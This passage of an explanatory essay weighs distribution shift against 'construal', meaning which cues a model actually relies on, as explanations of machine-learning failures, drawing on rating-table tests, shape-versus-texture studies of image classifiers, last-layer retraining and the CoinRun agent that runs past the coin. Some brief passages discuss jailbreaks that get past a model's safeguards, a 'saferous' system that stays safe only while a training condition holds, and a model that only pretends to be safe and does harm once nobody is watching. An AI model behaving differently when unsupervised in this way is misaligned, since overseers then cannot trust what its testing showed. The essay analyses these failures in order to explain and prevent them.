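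Nickel illustrated the problem with MovieLens 100k, a standard set of film ratings. He built 100 complete tables of rank 50 that fitted the known ratings almost perfectly. On half of the missing ratings, two such tables differed by between 23% and 49% of the full range, depending on the pair. A model could therefore match one table exactly and be badly wrong about another, but get the same test score in both cases. The problem also affects some groups more than others. At rank 60, a test would be valid for 67% of the technicians in the data but only 14% of the homemakers, assuming their tastes are equally complex.

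More data of the same kind would help very slowly. In an example with ten million users, the service would need, on average, at least 2 × 10²¹ more samples to get one from a randomly chosen user. Nickel recommends collecting the ratings that would enlarge the core, and applies the same reasoning to tests of whether language models can answer questions about any fact.

The result depends on how demanding the task is and how little we assume. Predicting ratings only for films people are likely to watch is easier than filling in the whole table, and someone who knew that tastes were simple could trust the test for more users. Nickel keeps the assumptions weak because a test cannot confirm the assumptions it relies on. A mismatch between the ratings people give and the ratings the service wants to predict is a distribution shift, but shift alone does not make the test invalid. The proof also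 requires that the data be too sparse for the complexity of the tastes.

### Whether there is a distribution to shift

People usually understand the third premise as a comparison between two probability distributions. Höltgen and Williamson (2026) argue in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* that no true distributions of this kind exist when the cases are people.

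The frequencies in the whole population can be a poor definition of the true distribution when few people share a profile. Suppose only three people among millions have a certain profile, with a very high income and good prospects, and two of them default on a loan. It would be odd to say that the true probability of default for this profile is two thirds, and unwise to refuse loans because of it. Lenders want a model to capture a general pattern, such as a link between higher income and fewer defaults.

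The frequencies also depend on whom we count. Höltgen and Williamson trained pairs of models to predict income in the four largest American states, one model on census data from 2017 and the other on data from 2014 to 2017. The models in each pair were similarly accurate on the 2018 data, but for about 10% of people, the predictions of the better-tuned models differed by at least 10%. The frequencies also depend on which characteristics we use to group people. A person's risk of lung cancer depends on whether we compare them with everyone of their age, smokers of their age, or smokers of their age who eat the same food. If we add enough characteristics, the person is the only member of the group.

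Höltgen and Williamson propose to reason about finite populations instead. They imagine an urn that contains every case of interest, l + k in total. The training data are l cases drawn from it without replacement. They then count the possible draws that would give a misleading training error. Let h be the VC dimension of the candidate rules. If k ≥ l > 2/ε, the share of draws in which some rule's error on the remaining k cases differs from its training error by more than ε is less than

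9 × (2l)^h/h! × exp(−ε²l/4)

With h = 3, ε = 0.05 and l = 70,000, fewer than 1 in 2,000 possible draws are misleading.

This is nearly the same as a classical result for distributions, but it is only a count of possible draws, so it doesn't establish whether the actual training data are one of the misleading ones. Training cases come from the past and deployment cases from the future, so nobody has sampled them at random from a single population. To conclude that the training data are probably representative, we must also assume that every draw was equally likely.

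In this framework, a shift is a difference between the people in the training data and the people the model is used on. Höltgen and Williamson want developers to say in what respect the two groups must be similar for a particular model and measure of error. They also object that a shift between distributions can be almost arbitrary when each probability is calculated from only two or three people. If two of three people with the rare profile default this year and neither of two does next year, the recorded default rate falls from 67% to 0%. One could call this a concept shift, even though what leads people to default may not have changed.

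Defenders of the concept can reply that a distribution is only a modelling device, and that like many idealizations in science it has proved useful. Cai and colleagues did not need to believe that a true distribution of workers exists in order to divide a loss of accuracy into parts. Höltgen and Williamson anticipate this reply and answer that the idealization has drawbacks, since it encourages people to treat a prediction as the discovery of a fact about a person. The Austrian employment service, for instance, defended a model of job seekers by saying that it followed "the real chances on the labour market as far as possible". Such language can hide decisions about whom to count and what to record. This objection is about how people use and defend models, and it does not affect most of the mathematics.

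Both sides can agree that a distribution describes a roulette wheel well, because the wheel's frequencies remain stable even when players learn more about it. Höltgen and Williamson accept distributions for gambling devices and pseudo-random number generators, and they allow that many languages may also be stable enough.

The dispute matters less for explaining failure than it first appears. Under either view, a difference in frequencies summarizes many separate differences between cases. Developers can use it to decide where to look, but the cause is whatever produced the difference, such as the languages people speak in California and Puerto Rico.

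### Differences that are always available

The third premise of the argument from safe training is hard to refute because any two collections of cases differ in some way. At the very least, deployment happens later than training.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) invents the word "saferous" to mean safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. The condition can be any that holds throughout training and stops holding in deployment. A system trained on safe answers has also been trained on saferous answers, because the two are the same during training. If the system becomes dangerous in deployment, we can say that it learned to be saferous and that the condition changed, but we could say this after any failure of this kind, whatever caused it.

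Explaining a failure by a shift is circular if the failure is the only evidence for the shift. In that case, "the model failed because of a shift" adds nothing to "the model failed after passing its tests". An explanation that fits every possible failure also cannot be used to predict any particular one. Plaut does not attribute every failure to shift, since he excludes rare errors, known faults and harm that arises only when several individually safe agents interact. But he uses "shift" broadly enough to include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a language model's safeguards, and the change from being supervised to being unsupervised.

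Saying that a model failed because it received a successful jailbreak is nearly circular, since a prompt counts as one only if the safeguards fail. Describing the prompts in some other way, for example as requests in a language that was rare in safety training, is more informative. Developers can then write new requests in that language and see whether the safeguards fail on those too.

The loss of supervision is a more specific difference, and one could test it by varying whether a system appears to be supervised. But it doesn't separate a system that tries to be safe and fails from one that doesn't try, a distinction Plaut considers significant. Both might do harm once nobody is watching, the first because nobody corrects its mistakes and the second because it was only pretending to be safe.

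Even a precisely described difference may explain only part of a failure. Plaut gives the example of a coffee-making robot that trained on uncluttered surfaces and then encounters one with a vase on it. Its training data don't establish whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. The new vase explains why the data didn't settle what the robot should do, but not why a robot would break the vase, because one that moved carefully around it would have faced the same shift. The rest of the explanation has to come from the robot's inductive bias.

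Ebtekar and colleagues suggest a way to separate the data's contribution to a failure from the learning algorithm's. They consider a classifier that tells water birds from land birds by the water in the background, and compare it with Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every possible computer program and favours short ones. If the ideal method would make the same mistake, the data did not contain enough information to avoid it. Otherwise, a better algorithm might help. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, so the comparison can only be estimated. Still, it shows that two classifiers could fail after the same shift for different reasons.

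*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) argues that the relation between a task and a safe way of doing it is more complex than the relation between the task and any way of doing it. For a standard class of control problems, the paper proves that in many cases the best controller can change more sharply with the task when safety is required. Suppose the controller changes by at most 2 units per unit of change in the task without the safety requirement, and by up to 10 units with it. If the task changes by 0.1 units, the controller may then need to change by 0.2 units without the requirement and by 1 unit with it. This would help explain why a system can remain competent on a new task but stop being safe, which the newness of the task alone does not explain.

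### Fixing the measure in advance

The claim that distribution shift explains a model's failure becomes testable if researchers measure the shift before they know whether the model has failed. They would have to choose which variables to compare, how to measure the shift and what size of shift counts as large, then predict how much performance will fall. They should also examine deployments where the measured shift is small. It would count against the claim if performance fell sharply in those deployments, or if it didn't fall after a large shift that was predicted to reduce it.

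Some of the work described so far comes close to this. Zhang and colleagues measured how far the weather exceeded old records without using the forecasts' errors. The errors grew with that margin, for reasons still in dispute. People can also check Nickel's condition beforehand, because the k-core depends only on which ratings exist. But the condition predicts whether a test can be trusted, not whether the model will fail.

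A general-purpose measure may miss the change that matters. In work by Plaut and his collaborators, an agent learned the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. In new levels the coin was elsewhere, and the agent often ran past it to the right-hand wall. The researchers let the agent ask for help when a detector flagged the situation as unfamiliar. Several sophisticated detectors did no better than asking at random. Plaut suspects that moving a small coin is a subtler change than the ones these detectors were developed for.

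A simple method that gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at every step worked better. An agent that had missed the coin kept playing for longer, so it was more likely to ask at some point. This helped only because running to the wall did no harm in the game, and the method did not measure distribution shift.

The cow and camel classifier shows why a measure meant to predict failure has to depend on the model. Suppose we use the two cues, background and shape, to guess whether a photograph comes from the training region or the new one, with equal numbers from each. The best strategy is to guess "training" when the cues agree and "new" when they conflict. This is right 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the inputs have shifted. But the measure is the same for the background rule, which fails in the new region, and the shape rule, which does not. To predict which classifier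 will fail, we need to know which cue it uses and whether that cue will still indicate the animal in the new region.

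## Construal: what a system takes its input to be

The cue that a classifier uses is part of its construal of a photograph. A person's or system's construal of an input is which aspects of it they use to produce a response, and what they treat those aspects as. A classifier that follows the background rule uses only the landscape and treats a pasture as a sign of a cow. The term comes from research on people, who can react differently to the same situation because they interpret it differently.

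### Situations as people see them

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Mitchell Hamline's *Aaron Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024) describes an experiment in which Liberman, Samuels and Ross gave people this game under one of two names. Players were much more likely to cooperate in "The Community Game" than in "The Wall Street Game", where most of them ended up with fewer points. The name presumably affected what players thought the game was about and what they expected from each other. People who predicted the players' choices from their reputations greatly underestimated the effect of the name, and the reputations did not predict who cooperated.

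Ross and Nisbett (1991), in *The Person and the Situation*, counted the subjective nature of situations among the three main contributions of social psychology. Greenwood (1993), reviewing the book, illustrates the idea with bystanders at an emergency. People are less likely to help when others are present because they are less likely to see the event as a real emergency and as their own responsibility, not because they react automatically to the number of bystanders.

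People also tend to overlook that others may construe things differently. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) studied why people's own beliefs and habits bias their estimates of how many others share them. The bias was larger for questions that left more room for interpretation. Two people asked about modern art, for instance, may have different paintings in mind. Similarly, a developer who sees a cow in a photograph could assume that a classifier that answers "cow" is responding to the animal.

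Correct answers are weak evidence for that assumption. Ross and Nisbett compare everyday psychology with everyday physics, which assumes that a moving object gradually uses up a store of energy. That belief is false, but it works well enough where air and land slow everything down, and it causes serious trouble only in unusual places such as a laboratory or outer space. The background rule also gives mostly correct answers as long as cows stay on pastures.

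One of the book's best-known examples also shows how hard it is to establish how someone construed a situation. Seminary students on their way to give a practice sermon passed a man slumped in a doorway. About 63% of those with plenty of time helped him, compared with about 10% of those in a hurry. These figures do not show how the students construed the man, because those in a hurry may have failed to notice that he was ill, or may have noticed and walked on. If the only evidence for a construal is the behaviour it is meant to explain, the explanation is circular, just as it is circular to explain a model's failure by a distribution shift inferred only from that failure.

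Greenwood objects on different grounds. All the participants were seminary students, so the experiment cannot show how much depends on the person. Police officers or doctors might have reacted differently to the same situation. A study that follows a single classifier through a distribution shift has the same limitation, since another classifier might have stayed accurate.

### The value of a construal

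Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, turned construal into a mathematical model and measured it separately from what people did. In their model, a task consists of states, actions, the utility of each state, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend on many separate causes and effects, such as walking towards a sofa and bumping into it. A construal c is a subset of these cause-effect relationships. The planner combines the ones in the subset and ignores the rest:

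P_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ the product of φ_i(s′ | s, a) over all i in c

Here φ_i describes the effect of one cause, and the sign ∝ means that the products are rescaled to add up to 1. The planner then finds the plan π_c that would be best if P_c were true. The value of the construal is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

where VOR stands for "value of representation". U(π_c) is the utility the plan can be expected to yield in the real task, and C(c) is the mental cost of holding the construal, which Ho and colleagues set equal to the number of relationships in it.

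Suppose someone wants to cross a living room by one of three routes. The short route would be worth 10 points if it were clear, but a sofa in the way reduces that to 2. The middle route would be worth 8, but a coffee table reduces that to 1. The long route is clear and worth 7. A lamp stands in a corner, away from all three routes.

| What the person considers | Route chosen | Expected utility | Real utility | Cost | Value |
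|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | short | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sofa | middle | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Table | short | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sofa and table | long | 7 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Sofa, table and lamp | long | 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The best construal includes the sofa and the table but not the lamp. Considering only the sofa is worse than considering nothing, because the person then plans a route that runs into the table. Under this model, an omission matters if it leads to a plan that does worse in the real task, a definite test that the map metaphor lacks. Anyone who knows the task can apply this test before the person sets off.

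To test the model, Ho and colleagues asked 161 people to steer a dot through twelve on-screen mazes, each with seven obstacles in full view. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on an eight-point scale, later rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The model had predicted the probability that each obstacle would be part of a person's construal, and ratings were 0.133 higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in that probability. The difference was 0.115 when people could see the obstacles only before moving, and 0.106 when they gave their ratings after planning but before moving.

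Such ratings rely on people's accounts of their own awareness. In another experiment, 78 people completed a maze, then chose which of two obstacles had been in it and said how confident they were. The mazes included obstacles that were far from the best route but important for finding it, so distance from the route could not explain all the results. The model predicted both accuracy and confidence. Ho and colleagues also combined their model, which they call value-guided construal, with ten other predictors, including simple visual cues and models of how people search for a route. Removing value-guided construal worsened the fit more than removing any other predictor.

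The experiments don't explain how people find a good construal. Calculating a construal's value requires knowing the whole task, which a simplified construal is supposed to make unnecessary. Ho and colleagues leave this problem for later research.

Attention is probably part of the answer. People who notice one obstacle in these mazes also tend to notice the obstacles closest to it, even irrelevant ones. The original model does not predict this, though people's construals come closer to its predictions when the relevant obstacles are mostly on one side of the maze. A 2025 extension of the model therefore lets attention spread to neighbouring obstacles. The effect varies considerably from person to person, so two people with the same goal may construe the same maze differently.

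This is a theory of human planners, and it applies to neural networks only by analogy. People can form a new construal for every maze, whereas an image classifier normally keeps the same parameters after training. Training lowers the classifier's average loss on the training data; the classifier does not plan or weigh a cue's usefulness in the real task against mental effort. The two cases share a gap between how well a response should work according to a simplified construal and how well it works in the world. The person who ignores the furniture expects 10 points and gets 2. Similarly, a developer who relies on the background rule's test score expects the rule to work better in the new region than it does.

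### Registration, frames and model splintering

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, described a similar idea that he called "registration", which means taking the world to consist of particular objects, properties and relations. In his view, the world does not come already divided up this way. A person could register the same photograph as twelve cows, one herd or a stretch of farmland, and the correct answer to "how many?" depends on which of these the person asking has in mind.

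*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) uses "frame" for the variables, categories and class of models that an analysis takes for granted. (Fauriat takes responsibility for the article's argument and discloses that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, generated its prose.) Every prediction depends on a finite list of conditions. Fauriat argues that anything missing from the list does not widen the error bars, because it does not appear in the calculation. One example is a turkey that is fed every morning and is most confident of being fed again just before the holiday on which it is killed. Another is the space shuttle Challenger, where the engineering analysis paid too little attention to how the rubber seals would behave at temperatures outside the range of the data.

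Fauriat calls distribution shift machine learning's "operational name" for what falls outside the frame. On this view, the underlying fault is the choice of frame, and the difference between training and deployment only reveals it. The cow and camel example partly supports this, because a developer who records only the backgrounds sees no change in the inputs in the new region.

But even with a good frame, a classifier may ignore the animals' outlines, which are visible in the photographs. Fauriat's frame covers the training data, the loss function, the architecture and the way people use the system, so blaming the frame does not show which of these to change.

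Fauriat also argues that no procedure can certify a frame, because the procedure would have its own frame. This rules out a general guarantee, but people can still correct particular faults, as researchers did when they added language to the income model that had failed in Puerto Rico. Fauriat accepts that such corrections are possible but says they have to come from outside the system, for example from another person's point of view or from exploration.

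Some AI safety researchers call it "model splintering" when a concept stops being well defined under new conditions or in a more detailed description of the world. If a machine learns to sort red cubes from blue eggs, "red" and "cube" pick out the same objects until a blue cube arrives. The training examples don't determine which pile the blue cube belongs in. People may know the answer, as they do with a cow on a beach, and can supply it with a new label. In other cases, their own category is unclear. A cama is a cross between a camel and a llama, and more photographs of ordinary camels won't settle whether it should count as a camel, so someone has to decide.

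Concepts can also splinter without a distribution shift. Many biologists now divide African elephants into two species, the savanna elephant and the forest elephant. A classifier with the single label "African elephant" cannot make this distinction, even if it receives images of the same mix of animals as before.

### Designers' construal, learned construal and construal in context

These ideas concern different stages of making and using a model. Designers' construal is their choice of the variables, categories and labels that define a task. The health-care algorithm failed at this stage because its designers chose cost as the label. Deciding to treat all African elephants as one category is also an example of designers' construal.

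A model's learned construal is the set of cues and categories it actually relies on after training. The designers of the cow and camel classifier posed the right task and labelled every photograph correctly, but the model learned to rely on the background. Checking the labels would not have revealed this fault, so the designers would have had to test the model on photographs in which the cues conflict, as researchers have done with real vision systems.

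Construal in context is what a model takes a particular prompt, example or situation to be. A language model with fixed parameters might treat the same sentence as an instruction in one prompt and as text to translate in another. If it treats the sentence the wrong way, a clearer prompt may correct the mistake without retraining.

Inductive bias is only one possible cause of a learned construal, though the two are easy to confuse. A classifier may follow the background because the data favour it, as in the 90-and-95 version of the cow and camel example, or because of its inductive bias, as when background and outline both predict the label perfectly. The two classifiers would have the same construal, but a mild preference for outlines would correct only the second, because in the first the preference would have to be strong enough to outweigh the data.

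A construal also differs from a map, although Ho and colleagues compare the two. They use the example of two maps of Princeton, one for cyclists and one for drivers, which show different details of the same town. A map can contain details that its reader ignores. Similarly, a network may hold information about an animal's outline in its internal activity without using it to choose a label, so the outline is part of the network's map but not of its construal. People can also construe one map in different ways. For example, they could take the health-care algorithm's scores to show either cost or need.

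### When both cues are perfect in training

The difference between construal and distribution shift is clearest in the version with two perfect cues, where four rules fit the training data without error. Suppose we use the classifier in a region where the cues conflict in half of the photographs, with as many cows in deserts as camels on pastures.

| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the new region | Animals it mislabels there |
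|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape | 100% | 100% | none |
| Follow the background | 100% | 50% | cows in deserts, camels on pastures |
| "Cow" only if both cues point to a cow | 100% | 75% | cows in deserts |
| "Cow" if either cue points to a cow | 100% | 75% | camels on pastures |

All four rules have the same training distribution, deployment distribution and training error. Someone who knew only these facts could tell that a classifier might fail, but would need to know the rule each classifier uses to tell which one. Knowing the rules also distinguishes the two with 75% accuracy, which make opposite mistakes.

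The shift is still an essential part of the explanation, because the learned construal determines which photographs a model will get wrong, while the distribution determines how often those photographs occur. If q is the share of photographs in which the cues conflict, divided evenly as before, the background rule has an error rate of q, the two mixed rules have an error rate of q/2, and the shape rule makes no errors. When q is zero, none of the four rules fails.

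The distribution-shift account can also explain this failure. If the background is the only recorded input, the move to the new region is a concept shift. The background rule fails because the relation between the background and the label has changed. A defender of this account could argue that construal therefore adds nothing new. But this explanation requires choosing the variables according to what the model uses, so it already includes the learned construal. The two accounts are compatible, and a complete explanation needs the information in both.

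Two well-chosen photographs are enough to show which of the four rules a network follows. If it labels a cow in a desert "camel", it is not using the shape rule or the rule that accepts either cue. A camel on a pasture then separates the remaining two, because the background rule gives "cow" and the rule that requires both cues gives "camel". Real photographs contain far more than two cues, and a network need not follow a simple rule, so a real test would need many more pictures.

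### A definition in terms of behaviour

One objection to the whole account is that "taking" a picture of a cow to be a picture of a pasture seems to require a mind. A network might have no idea what a cow or a pasture is. On this view, using the word "construal" assumes an understanding that nobody has shown to exist.

The account doesn't need that assumption if it defines construal by how responses change. A model f relies on a cue if changing only that cue changes f's answer for at least one input. The strength of the reliance is the share of inputs for which this happens. Changing the background always changes the background rule's answer, and changing the shape never does. For each of the two mixed rules, changing either cue changes the answer for half of the inputs if all four combinations of shape and background are equally common.

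Reliance alone doesn't distinguish the two mixed rules, so the definition must also include which inputs a model treats alike. The rule that requires both cues groups a cow in a desert with camels, while the rule that accepts either cue groups it with cows. In the definition of construal, "as what" refers to this grouping. A classifier takes a cow in a desert to be a desert scene when it gives the picture the same answer as other desert scenes, whatever animal they show.

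By this definition, even a thermostat has a construal. If someone holds a candle under it in a cold room, it switches off the heating, as it would in a warm room, because it responds to the temperature at its sensor. It doesn't need to understand warmth to do this. Some systems may have a richer kind of understanding, but we can explain their errors without assuming that they do.

The definition also lets developers avoid the circularity in the seminary example. Before deployment, they can change one cue at a time, record how the model's answers change, and use the results to predict errors on new cases. If a classifier ignores the background in these tests but later fails only when backgrounds change, the proposed construal was wrong or incomplete.

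Changing only one cue is harder in a photograph than in a table with two columns. Cropping a picture to the animal, as Beery and colleagues did, changes more than the background. Pasting a cow onto sand can leave unnatural edges or shadows, and the model may respond to those. The cues are also named by people, and the names may not match what the model uses. If a classifier changes its answer when someone replaces grass with sand, it may be relying on colour, texture or a pattern for which people have no word. Each of these would make it fail on different photographs.

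## Which cues trained vision systems and game-playing agents rely on

To find out which cue a vision system relies on, researchers need pictures in which the cues conflict, such as a cow on a beach. The best-known of these pictures combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, where texture means the repeating pattern on a surface, such as fur.

### Cats with elephant skin

In 2018, the standard image classifiers were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass small filters over an image. Many researchers thought CNNs recognized objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether texture matters more than shape. They made 1,280 images with style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. One image showed a cat with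 the skin of an elephant. All four networks had classified the original pictures correctly, so a network that called this cat an elephant could still recognize the cat in the original picture.

People and networks sorted the images into the same 16 categories. The shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for the widely used network ResNet-50, and between 17% and 43% for the other three networks.

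Stylized-ImageNet is a copy of ImageNet that gives each photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer reveals the label. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%, higher than that of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Since the architecture was the same, the original model's preference for texture must have come largely from its training data.

Networks trained on ImageNet had little need to learn whole shapes. A network that could see only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its five best guesses for 70% of ordinary photographs, compared with 10% when the same kind of network learned from stylized photographs. Like the pasture in the cow and camel example, local patterns in ImageNet are therefore good cues within the training data. Such a cue is a shortcut if it stops predicting the label in the conditions people care about.

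### Objections to the conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the images favoured texture. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and carried over pieces of shape along with the texture. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

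They instead weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt the overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shapes such as an ear. To weaken texture, they smoothed the surfaces but kept the edges. The table gives accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

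| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape and that CNNs have no inherent texture bias. But by their own measures, smoothing left about half of an image's texture, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of its shape. Some of the difference between 80% and 28% may therefore reflect how much of each cue they removed.

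The two experiments also measure different things. A classifier that can use either of two cues can still work when one is removed, but it has to follow one of them when they conflict. ResNet-50 could therefore keep 80% of its accuracy on smoothed photographs and still classify by texture in 78% of conflicts.

Part of the dispute is about terminology. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture full of small bottles as a bottle texture, whereas their critics would presumably call the outlines of those bottles local shape. Under either name, the older networks depended on small-scale detail more than people did. This dependence isn't always a fault. Networks trained on satellite images depend heavily on texture, according to Burgert and colleagues, and texture is much of what distinguishes a field from a housing estate.

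*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate problem with the shape bias score. A network that recognizes the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that recognizes them in 80% and 20%. Recognition rates can be low in practice. When ImageNet networks could choose from all of their labels instead of a short list, they named the shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%.

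Kim and colleagues instead measure a network's sensitivity to each cue separately. If the correct label for the cue is in place r when the network ranks all of its labels, then

sensitivity = average of 1/r

Sensitivity to a cue is scored by rank, with a first place counting as 1 and a tenth place as 0.1. On a new set of images with cleaner cues, texture made up 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined sensitivity to shape and texture, so the network was almost evenly balanced. On the older images, its preference for texture was 0.77. But the new images present each cue in as pure a form as possible, so they measure what a network can recognize and don't necessarily show which cue it follows when the two disagree.

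### Whole outlines

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a study in *iScience* that compared people with more than 200 neural networks. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, the researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. They turned some into black silhouettes and others into patches of texture without an outline. In another group, they filled each picture with many small copies of an object, which kept the object's details but destroyed its overall shape.

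None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all these conditions. People did better whenever the overall silhouette was the only cue. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail. He told reporters that current models are not entirely humanlike even though they are trained on enormous numbers of photographs taken by people, according to ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* (2026).

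The wrong labels are informative because a system that responds to the small repeated pattern would be likely to call a cat made of crosses a crossword puzzle. But the picture does contain such a pattern, and "cat" is the right answer only because people treat the outline as what counts. The pictures are also very unlike the photographs most networks are trained on, so their strangeness could explain some of the errors. Geirhos and colleagues had the same worry about silhouettes, which is why they turned to style transfer.

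*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* uses images that combine one object's outline with another's texture, rather than plain silhouettes. Five leading networks identified the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, a slight preference for shape. People told to name the shape were right in 87% of trials, so a network can have a balanced ratio of shape to texture answers and still recognize shape poorly, as Kim and colleagues warned. The networks had no such instructions, but they named either the shape or the texture in only about 61% of trials.

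Newer networks differ in how well they use overall shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses 72 pairs of animal pictures. The pictures in each pair consist of the same pieces arranged differently, so a network that relies only on the pieces cannot get both right. Some networks trained with captions or without labels did well. In the *iScience* study, networks trained on pictures with text were also closer to people on the whole, but they lost this advantage when the overall shape was disturbed or was the only cue.

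ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%, and the table above shows the effect of modern training. Both results are hard to reconcile with Kayyam's argument in *CNNs Don't See Shape* (2026) that texture bias is rooted in the architecture of convolutional networks and that more data will not remove it. There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that many networks don't combine the parts of an object into a whole as people do. Baker and Elder reached this conclusion about an earlier generation of networks in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature* (2022), by rearranging animal silhouettes while preserving their local features. It is therefore too broad to say that current image networks prefer texture, but they still don't match people on whole outlines.

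### Encoding a cue and relying on it

A network may compute a cue and still not use it to decide. The final layer of a classifier takes the numbers that the earlier layers have computed, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the earlier layers of the cow and camel classifier compute two numbers. The first, s, is 1 for a cow-like shape and −1 for a camel-like one. The second, b, is 1 for a pasture and −1 for a desert. In the 90-and-95 version, the best final layer is

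score = 2.20 s + 2.94 b

and the answer is "cow" when the score is positive. The weights are the natural logarithms of the odds, 9 and 19. Since 2.94 is larger than 2.20, the background decides every case. The shape changes how confident the network is but never changes its answer, so the network has the shape cue without relying on it.

Now suppose a developer keeps the earlier layers as they are and refits only the final layer, using photographs in which half of the cows stand in deserts and half of the camels on pastures. The odds for the background are now 1 to 1, so its weight falls to zero:

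score = 2.20 s

Where backgrounds are uninformative, accuracy rises from 50% to 90%. The network processes each photograph exactly as before until the last step.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that real networks can behave in much the same way. One of their tests used Waterbirds, a set of artificial pictures of water birds and land birds against water or land. In the training data, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 was about 75% accurate on its worst combination of bird and background. The researchers then refitted the final layer on a small set with equal numbers of all four combinations, and this figure rose to about 93%. Average accuracy on the original mix of pictures fell from about 98% to 94%, as expected when a network stops using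 a cue that is useful there.

The network must therefore have encoded a good deal about the birds themselves before the refit. If a network has never encoded the useful cue, developers have to train more of it or start again with other data, but if it has encoded the cue and given it too little weight, a correction that takes much less training may be enough. Both networks would make the same mistakes after the same distribution shift, so developers could not tell from the errors alone which remedy to use.

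The network had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, before it saw the misleading pictures, so some of the information it uses to recognize birds probably came from there. The method also requires someone to know which background is misleading and to collect a balanced set of pictures. It works less well for some cues than for others. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the final layer of an ImageNet network on stylized images, the network relied more on shape, but the shift was much smaller than when developers train the whole network on such images.

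### Equal scores and different cues

When both cues are perfect, four different rules fit the cow and camel data. This is an example of underspecification, in which many different models do equally well on the training and test data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues looked for underspecification in real networks in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

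In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet using the same procedure. Only the random seed varied, which determines a network's starting values and the order of the training photographs. All the copies were about 76% accurate on the ordinary test set, with almost no difference between them. The researchers then ran stress tests, each using images altered in a particular way. On pixelated images, the spread in accuracy between the copies was more than ten times as wide as on the ordinary test.

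All 50 copies had the same training distribution and faced the same stress test, so neither can explain why one copy did better than another. The copies must have learned somewhat different rules. A developer who picked a copy by its ordinary test score would in effect have picked its behaviour on pixelated images at random.

The experiment doesn't identify those rules, and underspecification explains only part of the failure. All 50 copies did far worse on pixelated images than on ordinary ones, and on some other stress tests they all lost nearly the same amount of accuracy. This shared loss must have another cause, such as a cue that every copy learned or information that the altered images no longer contain.

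### The coin and the end of the level

Underspecification also affects agents that learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program chooses actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. Training adjusts the program to collect more reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that plays CoinRun. During training, the coin was at the right-hand end, and the agent received reward only for reaching it. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ran past it. Plaut and his collaborators later used this failure in their work on asking for help.

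The agent still jumped over gaps and avoided enemies in the new levels, so it hadn't lost its skills. In every training level, trying to get the coin and trying to reach the end had earned the same reward, and the agent had learned something closer to trying to reach the end.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in about 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. This supports the explanation, because in those levels the coin and the end of the level could be in different places. It also shows that a little contrary evidence may be enough to reduce reliance on a cue that has otherwise been perfect. In the 90-and-95 version of the cow and camel example, the cues conflict in 14% of the photographs, but the model still relies on the background because it indicates the correct animal in most of those cases. In the altered CoinRun levels, the coin was the correct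 goal whenever it was not at the end of the level.

The experiment supports the conclusion that the agent's actions depended much more on the layout of the level than on the position of the coin. It does not establish that the agent had the goal of reaching the wall, because an agent that had learned only to keep moving right would behave in nearly the same way. Distinguishing between these explanations would require levels that end on the left.

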